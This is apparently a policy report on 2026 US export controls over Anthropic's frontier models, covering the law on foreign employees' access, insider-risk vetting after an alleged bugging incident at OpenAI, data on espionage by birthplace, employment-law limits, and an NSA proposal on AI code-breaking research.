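The order did not exempt citizens of Five Eyes countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but after 12 June Anthropic would have needed a licence to give the same testers access again. This is hard to reconcile with the order's aim. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, and British government testers were helping to make the models harder to misuse.

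The order also applied regardless of a person's job. A foreign engineer repairing Fable 5's safeguards needed a licence, just as an anonymous customer abroad did. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that a control on Anthropic's foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The exemption of 26 June only partly solved this, because it gave those researchers access to Mythos 5, while the reported weakness was in Fable 5.

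Anthropic could apply for licences, but the usual process suits a few specialists better than a whole workforce. If the bureau had kept to its rule of one person per application, Anthropic would have had to apply separately for every foreign employee who needed the models.

#### An earlier idea to bar foreign staff

The Information, a technology news site, reported that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models. According to Just Security's summary of the report, industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June.

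The Information also described a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff. According to the retelling in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), Kwon wrote that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

These reports show that the idea had reached senior officials, but not that Lutnick was trying to carry it out. His letter covered two models at one company, and he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restrictions before he restored public access. The order looks more like an attempt to stop the spread of two models, with little thought for the employees it would affect. Even so, it may still worry researchers who are deciding whether to move to California.

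### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows the bureau to inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in certain countries will obtain or use the item.

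An export control specialist told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before. The second lets the department privately send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and binds only that company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how the department had often used similar letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

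Section 744.22 is a poor basis for a worldwide ban because it concerns listed countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. The department could reply that a ban limited to those countries would not work because a Chinese agency can easily open an account through a company in Canada. That argument is reasonable for anonymous customers, but it does not apply to Anthropic's own employees, whose identities and nationalities the company already knows.

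#### Whether using a model is an export

The more basic objection is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send a question over the internet and get an answer back, while the weights stay on the servers that run the model.

The bureau had long accepted this distinction for other software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies that sell online software have relied on those opinions ever since, and the bureau still had them on its website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June 2026.

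Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. A person must learn something that reveals the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet learns nothing about how Anthropic built the model.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June, and critics of the order took it as a sign that the bureau did not yet have this power. The bill supports their view but does not prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

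The government has two possible replies. One is that access to a model may eventually give away what its weights contain, if enough of its answers can reproduce much of its ability. In distillation, a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* counters that skilled engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out.

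The other reply is stronger. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. As Rozenshtein explains, a model's answer could meet that definition if it helped someone build or operate a controlled tool for cyberattacks. The customer does receive the answer, so there would be a release. But this reasoning supports controls on certain answers, and most questions to a model do not involve controlled items. To justify a ban on all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter did not name the controlled items he had in mind.

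*Harvard Law Review* also suggests that Fable 5 might fall outside the EAR because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. This is less convincing and hard to reconcile with its main argument, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic has not published it either.

The department's case was much stronger for employees who could open or copy the weights. Those employees receive the technology itself, and showing it to a foreign person in San Francisco looks like an ordinary deemed export. But the department would still have needed a valid control on the weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, and has a policy of not enforcing it. The department therefore had to rely entirely on Lutnick's two emergency powers.

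### The official defence and the abandoned lawsuit

In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Members asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but he would not confirm it. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call."

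When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order. They review applications for export licences, but he said an "is informed" letter does not need their approval.

Kessler's answer covers only one of the two legal grounds. Four House members had asked about the other in their June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They pointed out that section 4817 has its own process for identifying an emerging technology, including consultation between agencies and public notice. If the department needed section 4817 to make the models subject to control, it could not avoid that process by sending the result in a private letter.

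A court might have settled the matter in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Among other things, it argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

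Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. This left the main legal question unanswered. In a future dispute, the department can argue that it has controlled access to a model before, and a company can reply that no judge has approved it.

### The case for and against orders to a single company

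An "is informed" letter lets officials act within hours when they discover a new danger. Writing a general rule can take months, and a public proposal might draw attention to the weakness officials want to contain. If a model could give a hostile agency a powerful new weapon, even a few weeks' delay could be serious.

The need to act quickly is a better explanation for the first letter than for the lack of any rule afterwards. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not specify what would count as a breach, and the letter gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Other labs did not receive the full text of the commitments, so they cannot use them to judge what the department expects.

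The order, a letter to Anthropic, also did not apply to the company's competitors. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 could. If so, the order disadvantaged one company without removing the danger. The administration might have had evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous, but it has not published any.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the July hearing that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He expected further rules on frontier models and said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of models if they did not cooperate.

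After that warning, labs may not feel free to refuse to join the voluntary scheme set up by the executive order of 2 June, because they have seen Anthropic lose its two best models for 18 days. Under the scheme, labs share models with the government before release. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Mayer Brown suggests a fairer method, in which the bureau would publish a temporary control on any model above stated technical thresholds, using the EAR category for newly important technologies. Every lab could then check whether its models were covered and which employees needed licences. Setting good thresholds would be difficult, because a model's hacking ability depends on its safeguards as well as its size. But officials must already have some standard in mind when they restrict one model and not another.

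### Matching access to the job

Companies in other industries have long used technology control plans to employ foreign nationals around controlled technology. The bureau looks for six things in a plan:

- a commitment from management;
- physical security;
- information security;
- personnel screening;
- training;
- regular checks that the plan is working.

Just Security recommends that labs adapt these plans to AI. An aerospace company can record who opened a particular file, but a lab should also record employees' prompts to its internal models and the responses, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

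#### Contacts as well as nationality

The screening could be modelled on section 126.18 of the ITAR, which shows how the State Department assesses a person's risk when it does not rely on nationality alone. The section applies to foreign companies that receive American military technology and employ people of other nationalities, so an American lab cannot use it to avoid a licence.

Under the main version of the exemption, the employer can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise, it must obtain a nondisclosure agreement and screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries such as China. As set out in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, these include:

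- regular travel to the country;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- continued allegiance to it;
- business relationships there;
- a home there;
- a salary or other regular payments from it.

Nationality alone does not bar an employee, but anyone with substantive contacts in the most restricted countries is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The employer must keep its screening records for five years.

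The test is fairer than a nationality rule because it can also identify a French engineer with a secret consulting contract in Beijing. But it is less generous to Chinese nationals than it first appears, because someone who calls her parents in Chengdu every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and a strict employer could exclude almost every recent arrival from China on that basis. A separate exemption, for people who hold only the nationalities of NATO members, EU countries and a few other allies, does not require this screening. The AUKUS exemption for British and Australian dual nationals is in the same section.

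#### Three jobs at a frontier lab

A lab could combine the contacts test with the risk-based vetting that Just Security recommends, as far as employment and privacy law allow. The table shows how this would work for three employees on work visas.

| Job | What the employee can reach | Suitable checks | Likely position under export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineer | Released models and ordinary product code | Immigration status and government watch lists | Normally no licence |
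| Evaluator of weapons-related outputs | Unreleased models and answers that may contain controlled information | A review of substantive contacts; records of questions and answers | May need an EAR or ITAR licence; a Chinese national should expect an ITAR refusal |
| Engineer who can copy model weights | The complete model | A detailed questionnaire, checks on foreign influence and finances, and continuing review | Depends on whether the government controls those weights |

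The product engineer might build a tool that helps customers search their documents. She uses the same model as the public and cannot copy it, so her nationality makes little difference to the risk. She would still have lost access to Fable 5 under the June order, which shows how far the order departed from ordinary practice.

The evaluator tests whether a model will give dangerous help with weapons. If it does, the answer he sees may be controlled technical data. If he is Chinese, the lab would do best to keep him off weapons evaluations and give him other safety work, such as testing whether a model deceives its users. He could still have access to frontier models generally. If he is British, the lab could apply for a licence or look for an exception, but it should settle the matter before he starts the tests. The lab should also ask about former nationalities, because they count under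 the ITAR.

The engineer who can copy weights could do the most damage, but export law may not require the lab to do anything about it. Without an enforceable government control on the weights, the lab needs no licence to give her access, and even a new control would not apply to her once she had a green card. The lab therefore has to rely mainly on its own safeguards, such as requiring a second person to approve any transfer. It should apply the same safeguards to citizens and permanent residents in the same job, since they could copy the weights just as easily.

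## The arrest of an OpenAI engineer and the limits on vetting foreign employees

On 9 October 2026, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

The arrest revived fears that American technology companies are hiring spies. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, and his citizenship interview was due in November. Export law therefore treated him as a US person, and OpenAI almost certainly could not have lawfully rejected him just because he was not a citizen.

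### What the FBI alleges

Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years, according to Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, an Associated Press report. He graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016, spent five years at Meta and joined OpenAI in July 2025. The FBI alleges that:

- from 24 September, he used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build, install and encrypt an audio recorder;
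- on about 28 September, he wrapped a small device in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the conference room's television;
- on 5 October, he went back into the room and looked behind the television;
- at about the same time, he left a bag in another room, in which OpenAI staff found his wallet, his identification and a similar device.

The engineer was not authorized to use the conference room, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near it almost a dozen times in September (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

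An OpenAI team that searches for hidden surveillance equipment found the device on 30 September. The company told the FBI and put a camera in the room, then dismissed Alfozan on the day of his arrest. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, called his return to the room a continued breakdown in security. That may be unfair, because OpenAI was coordinating with the FBI by then and the new camera recorded him. The earlier failure is harder to excuse, because he could enter a room with no camera where executives discussed unreleased research and dealings with the government.

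On 13 October OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not rule out the loss of recorded conversations, which could reveal a lab's plans without exposing any code.

Prosecutors have since said they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. These included dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). If that is right, he made some of them before the device was in the conference room, perhaps at meetings he attended. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

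### The missing espionage charge

Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. To convict him, prosecutors do not have to prove that he was working for anyone else. They have said he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

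The evidence of a Saudi connection is suggestive but disputed. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan and repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture. Alfozan reportedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. He seems to have been considering a job offer, though his reply does not rule out something more serious.

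He had also booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers say he bought them for his paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation. His wife and baby son left the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official arranged. The defence says that the official was her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

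Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused the engineer bail on 19 October. A letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay the whole bond, whatever the amount, troubled him. He changed his mind and granted bail on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

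Alfozan had to put up $500,000 of the $1 million bond, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

Tse was deciding whether Alfozan would flee, not whether he was guilty. Prosecutors opposed his release and said the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was over. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, was worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should.

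### Does citizenship predict who spies?

The broadest count comes from Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration. His *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021) identifies 1,485 people convicted of spying or related crimes on American soil from 1990 to 2019. The count includes theft of trade secrets, so it is more relevant to AI labs than a count of government spies would be.

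| Place of birth | Convicted spies | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 (39.3%) | 1 in 13.1 million |
| All other countries | About 890 (59.9%) | 1 in 2.2 million |
| China alone | 184 (12.4%) | 1 in 404,000 |

Foreign-born people were therefore about six times as likely as native-born Americans to be convicted spies, and people born in China about 32 times as likely. These figures are evidence that country of birth is relevant when an employer assesses this risk.

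The rates still overstate the difference inside a lab because they cover whole populations, including children, retirees and the many workers with no access to valuable secrets. Immigrants from China are much more likely than the average American to work in science and engineering. A comparison of engineers with similar access would probably find a smaller gap, but nobody appears to have done that comparison.

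The figures also depend on whom the government investigates. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a Cardozo Law Review article on prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, found that as many as one in five Asian-Americans accused of spying may have been innocent, compared with 11 percent of defendants with Western names. The article warns that bias is not the only possible explanation. Conviction data also exclude spies who were never caught, whose birthplaces are unknown.

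More importantly for a citizenship rule, Nowrasteh counted people by birthplace, so a naturalised American from Shanghai and a Chinese citizen on a work visa fall into the same group. The count therefore cannot show whether becoming a citizen changes the risk.

#### Spies who were American citizens

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research group, studies only American citizens. Its researcher Katherine Herbig examined 209 Americans who began committing espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. All of them would have met the citizenship requirement for a clearance.

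An earlier edition, from 2008, covered 173 people. Those who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised and to have foreign ties, but 65 percent of American spies were still native-born, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Only about one in 20 American citizens in those years was naturalised, so naturalised citizens were heavily overrepresented among the spies.

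The sample for the most recent years was only 11 people, who had begun since 2000. The Washington Times (2008) reported that four were naturalised citizens and nine held security clearances. Three of the nine had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied.

Both sets of studies suggest that foreign ties matter, and government adjudicators already consider those ties when they assess citizens. Neither shows that risk drops when someone becomes a citizen. Of the 276 people who spied for China in Nowrasteh's figures from the Cato Institute, 62 percent were born there and 24 percent were born in the United States. A lab that excluded everyone born in China would have missed more than a third of them, and one that excluded only non-citizens would have missed more.

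### Why a rare crime is hard to screen for

One group can have a much higher rate of spying than another and still contain almost no spies. This base-rate problem affects every method of screening.

*A lab employs 1,000 people born in China. At Nowrasteh's rate, it should expect one of them to be convicted of spying every 404 years. The real danger at a frontier lab is surely greater, because its secrets are valuable and some spies escape detection. If the danger is 100 times greater, the lab should expect one case about every four years. The same assumption gives one case every 131 years for 1,000 native-born employees.*

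In this example, the lab would have to exclude 1,000 people to prevent one case every four years. It would also need to replace them, and the replacements would also carry some risk.

Individual checks do better than exclusion, but they produce many false alarms.

*The lab checks all 1,000 people, one of whom is a spy. The check catches 90 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent people, which would be very good for a test of loyalty. It will flag about 50 innocent employees and will probably flag the spy. Each flagged person has less than a 2 percent chance of being the spy.*

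A lab that dismissed everyone the check flagged would lose about 50 innocent people for each spy it caught. False alarms would do much less harm if the lab used a flag as a reason to ask more questions or watch access records more closely. The calculation is therefore a reason not to treat a warning sign as proof of spying, though looking for warning signs may still be worthwhile.

Supporters of strict rules can reasonably reply that the harm from a theft also matters, because a lab cannot recover a model once a hostile government has copied it. If one theft could change the balance of military power, even a small reduction in risk might justify rules with serious drawbacks. That argument is more convincing for the few people who can copy a model's weights than for the thousands who cannot.

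### What exposed earlier insiders

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, worked as a software engineer at Google. In March 2024 a grand jury charged him with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

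Google hired Ding in 2019, and prosecutors dated the first thefts to 2022, so even a thorough background check at hiring could not have found them. Prosecutors said he copied material into a notes application, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work.

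The closest precedent for a Saudi case is from Twitter. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* alleges that Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the government. Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, left for Saudi Arabia before he could be arrested. In August 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo, an American citizen, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes.

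| Employee | Citizenship | Would a citizens-only rule have excluded him? | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI (awaiting trial) | Saudi | Yes, until he naturalised | A search for hidden devices, then cameras |
| Ding, Google | Chinese | Yes | Evidence of his uploads and outside work |
| Alzabarah, Twitter (charged but not tried) | Saudi | Yes | An FBI investigation |
| Abouammo, Twitter | American | No | An FBI investigation |

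In four well-known cases, the alleged misconduct began after the company had hired the person, and investigators found it through his behaviour at work or his contact with foreign officials. These cases are better evidence about timing than about how often foreign nationals spy, which four cases cannot establish. Labs that focus mostly on checks before hiring will miss people who change their minds, fall into debt or receive an offer later.

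### Can a lab hire only citizens?

A private employer in the United States generally cannot reserve its jobs for citizens. Under section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1986, employers with at least four employees may not discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or dismiss protected workers. The protected groups are:

- US citizens and nationals;
- most recent permanent residents;
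- refugees and people with asylum.

Permanent residents can lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. People on work visas do not have it.

There are three main exceptions. An employer may require citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It may also do so when the Attorney General decides that the restriction is essential for doing business with the government. Finally, an employer may choose a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen.

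The first exception lets a lab reserve a job for citizens if the job requires a security clearance. It does not let the lab require citizenship of everyone in the building just because a few of them do classified work.

**Example: three applicants for one job**

*A lab wants an engineer to maintain the servers that hold its model weights. The work is unclassified. The three best applicants are a Chinese citizen with a new green card, an Iranian with asylum and a Chinese citizen on a work visa.*

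*The lab cannot reject the first two because they are not citizens. Section 1324b does not protect the third, so a general policy of not employing people on work visas would not break it. But if the lab accepts British visa holders and rejects Chinese ones, it risks a claim of national-origin discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.*

An older civil rights law, section 1981, gives everyone in the United States the same right to make contracts. Some courts have applied it to private employers that discriminate against non-citizens, so even a general policy against visa holders carries some legal risk.

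#### The suit against SpaceX

The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023 for discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, and for refusing to consider or hire them. SpaceX had wrongly said that export law allowed it to employ only citizens and permanent residents. Export law also treats refugees and people with asylum as US persons. According to the complaint, only one of SpaceX's more than 10,000 hires between September 2018 and May 2022 had stated in his application that he had asylum.

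The department brought the case before an administrative judge. SpaceX responded by suing in Texas, arguing that the Constitution did not allow such judges to hear the case. In November 2023 a federal court there found that the argument was likely to succeed and halted the administrative case. The department moved to drop its case in February 2025, when Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, was a senior adviser to President Trump.

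No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated, so the case did not change the law. It did show that enforcement depends partly on the administration in office. A lab would be unwise to rely on lenient enforcement, because rejected applicants can bring their own complaints and a later administration may be stricter.

Employers can also break the law after making an offer. In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that the company's export checks required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. A lab needs to know whether a new employee is a US person, but it should keep that question separate from the proof of identity and right to work that every new employee provides.

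### What California allows a lab to investigate

Most leading American labs are headquartered in or near San Francisco. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The act would normally cover a counterintelligence check by a private investigator.

Before ordering a report, the employer must tell the person in a separate document which firm will do the work, why the report is wanted and what it will cover. The person must agree in writing and can ask for a copy. If an interview with a friend or neighbour produces damaging information, the firm must normally confirm it with another source or show that the interviewee was the best possible source. The firm generally cannot report convictions more than seven years old.

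These protections are sensible when an investigator has confused someone with another person or a former neighbour bears a grudge. They are awkward in counterintelligence, which often depends on secrecy. An employee working for a foreign agency learns that the lab is investigating, what it plans to examine and later what it found. People who know something may refuse to speak to an investigator if the employee can read the report.

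Under the Act's exception for suspected misconduct, an employer that suspects a particular person can order a report without giving notice or asking for consent. The Act would not have required OpenAI to warn Alfozan once it had identified him as a suspect. Before that, the company could not have hired a firm to look secretly into his Saudi contacts merely because he was Saudi.

A lab can avoid some of these rules by using its own investigators, although it must still share certain public records they collect. Even then, California bars employers from asking for access to workers' personal social media, except in certain investigations. Several intelligence agencies routinely screen staff with lie detectors, but federal law stops most private employers from doing so.

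A lab in California can monitor its own computers and buildings much more freely than it can investigate its employees' private lives. The limit on investigating employees matters little, since the cases at Google and OpenAI both left evidence on company systems or premises.

### Three ways to manage the risk

#### Exclusion by nationality

Supporters of exclusion argue that labs cannot reliably detect a determined foreign agent and should therefore remove the people whom hostile governments can most easily pressure. They usually cite Chinese nationals, because of China's intelligence law and the government's power over relatives at home. Earlier in 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly considered barring foreign staff from frontier models. Senator Tom Cotton proposed in 2025 to keep citizens of China, Russia and some other countries out of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

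Exclusion is quick to apply, requires no judgement about individuals and does not depend on a suspect making a mistake. But labs could not impose it on permanent residents without a new law or another legal requirement, and it would not cover naturalised citizens whose parents face the same pressure.

This proposal does not fit the OpenAI case well. A rule aimed at China would not have affected Alfozan, who is Saudi. A rule against all non-citizens would have excluded him in October but perhaps not in December, because he might have become a US citizen by then.

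#### Risk-based vetting

Just Security recommends risk-based vetting, in which the checks depend on the job rather than the employee's citizenship. This avoids most of the discrimination problem, because the lab applies the same checks to everyone who does the same work.

Restricting who can copy the weights also limits false alarms. If only 50 people can copy them, a check that flags 5 percent of innocent people will produce two or three false alarms, few enough for the lab to investigate each one properly.

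The Alfozan case exposes a weakness in vetting staff according to their official access. Alfozan worked on products, so a lab using this approach might have given him only light checks, yet the harm he allegedly did came from a room he had no permission to enter. Labs therefore need to consider what people can reach in practice, including meeting rooms, unattended laptops and colleagues' conversations.

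#### Help from the government

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, offers labs government help with vetting their staff. This help is attractive because agencies have information that a lab cannot get. For example, an intelligence agency may have seen an applicant's name in a foreign official's messages, while a private investigator would find only a clean criminal record and good references.

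Deciding what an agency should tell the lab is the hard part. Sharing the evidence may reveal a secret source to people without clearances. But if the agency says only that someone is a concern, the lab will probably turn that person away without knowing why, and the applicant could not correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name. Even applicants who are refused a security clearance usually learn more about the reason.

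A good scheme would give the person a chance to answer, even if officials had to leave out some details. It would also limit requests to the most sensitive jobs. Otherwise labs would have an incentive to submit every foreign employee's name, and agencies would collect files on thousands of people nobody suspects of anything.

Government help would not solve the problem of timing either, because an agency's answer can go out of date. Clearance holders face continuing checks and must report foreign contacts, but a lab's employees have to report them only if their contracts say so. Requiring staff in sensitive jobs to report approaches from foreign governments or state-backed companies would be a simple improvement. The rule would have covered the Saudi recruitment offer, and it would give honest employees an easy way to protect themselves.

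### What labs do now

Labs say little about how they vet their staff, partly because the details would help people evade the checks. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening over concerns about Chinese spying. In July 2025 it described further measures at OpenAI, including fingerprint checks for some rooms, strict limits on internet connections and rules about which colleagues could discuss a secret project.

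OpenAI has also recruited people with security and intelligence backgrounds, including Paul Nakasone for its board, and has advertised for insider-risk investigators. Its team that searches for hidden devices does work that embassies and intelligence agencies have done for decades but few technology companies need.

That team found the device about two days after Alfozan allegedly installed it, which is impressive. But the recordings on his computer, if prosecutors have described them correctly, go back to the start of September, and the company had apparently not detected an employee recording meetings by other means.

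Former intelligence officers know how foreign agencies recruit people and can recognise an approach that an engineer might take for ordinary networking. They may also bring habits that are poorly suited to a private company. Government investigators can rely on broad consent forms, lie detectors and courts that rarely question their decisions, while a lab's investigators must work within employment law. Labs would benefit from having employment lawyers review any counterintelligence programme before it starts.

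### Do strict rules drive researchers away?

Excluding or alarming foreign researchers could improve a lab's security but make its models worse. There is reasonably good evidence of this effect at universities but little at companies.

The best evidence concerns the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and prosecuted academics, several of whom were later cleared. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for a 2023 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

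Scientists who consider leaving may not leave, and those who felt threatened may have been keener to answer the survey. Records of where scientists publish are more reliable. A related analysis from Stanford University found that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the programme began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better-paid jobs in China probably account for part of the increase.

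AI researchers seem less likely to leave. Most of the Chinese-origin researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked stayed at American institutions despite the China Initiative and years of worsening relations. But they were already established, and many had families, green cards and high salaries. A student in Beijing choosing between a doctorate in California and a job at a Chinese lab has much less to give up. The growing share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China suggests that strict rules may do more to deter people from coming than to make them leave.

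No published study has measured how researchers respond to vetting by a lab, but their response likely depends on what the vetting involves. Engineers already accept badge checks, logged access and a second person's approval for sensitive transfers, which apply to everyone. But someone barred from a project because of their citizenship can do nothing to satisfy the rule, and may conclude that they will lose their job under the next one.

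## The NSA's proposal to require clearances for AI code-breaking research

The National Security Agency (NSA) is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research at AI companies. Reuters reported this on 6 December 2026, citing two anonymous sources, in an article that The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The US government has mainly used clearances to protect its own secrets. The proposed rule would extend them to discoveries that private companies make with their own money, and could exclude foreign nationals who helped make those discoveries.

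### What is proposed and what is already in force

The NSA has shared its proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

| Measure | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work | Proposed |
| A first look for the NSA at significant findings | Proposed as a requirement; OpenAI and Anthropic have already reported some findings to the government |
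| Limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses | Proposed as a government rule; Anthropic has adopted its own ban |
| A pause in research at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Reportedly in effect, at the NSA's request |

According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic's research has been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that every company had complied.

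The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was helping to protect the companies from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). DiMolfetta pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The NSA's statement therefore does not deny the pause or the clearance proposal.

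At about the same time, Anthropic announced that customers may no longer use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The ban covers all customers, whatever their citizenship. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay by a University of Michigan cryptographer (Grubbs, 2026), Anthropic expects the ban to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models but admits that it may block some legitimate mathematics.

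Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some dangerous AI capabilities, including code-breaking, for government institutions and national laboratories.

### Why AI results in mathematics worried officials

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but finding those primes from their product could take it longer than a human lifetime. Nobody has proved that these problems must be hard, but cryptographers trust them because experts have searched for decades without finding a practical shortcut.

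AI models can now help search for weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two advances that did not affect any system in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed more serious discoveries: while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

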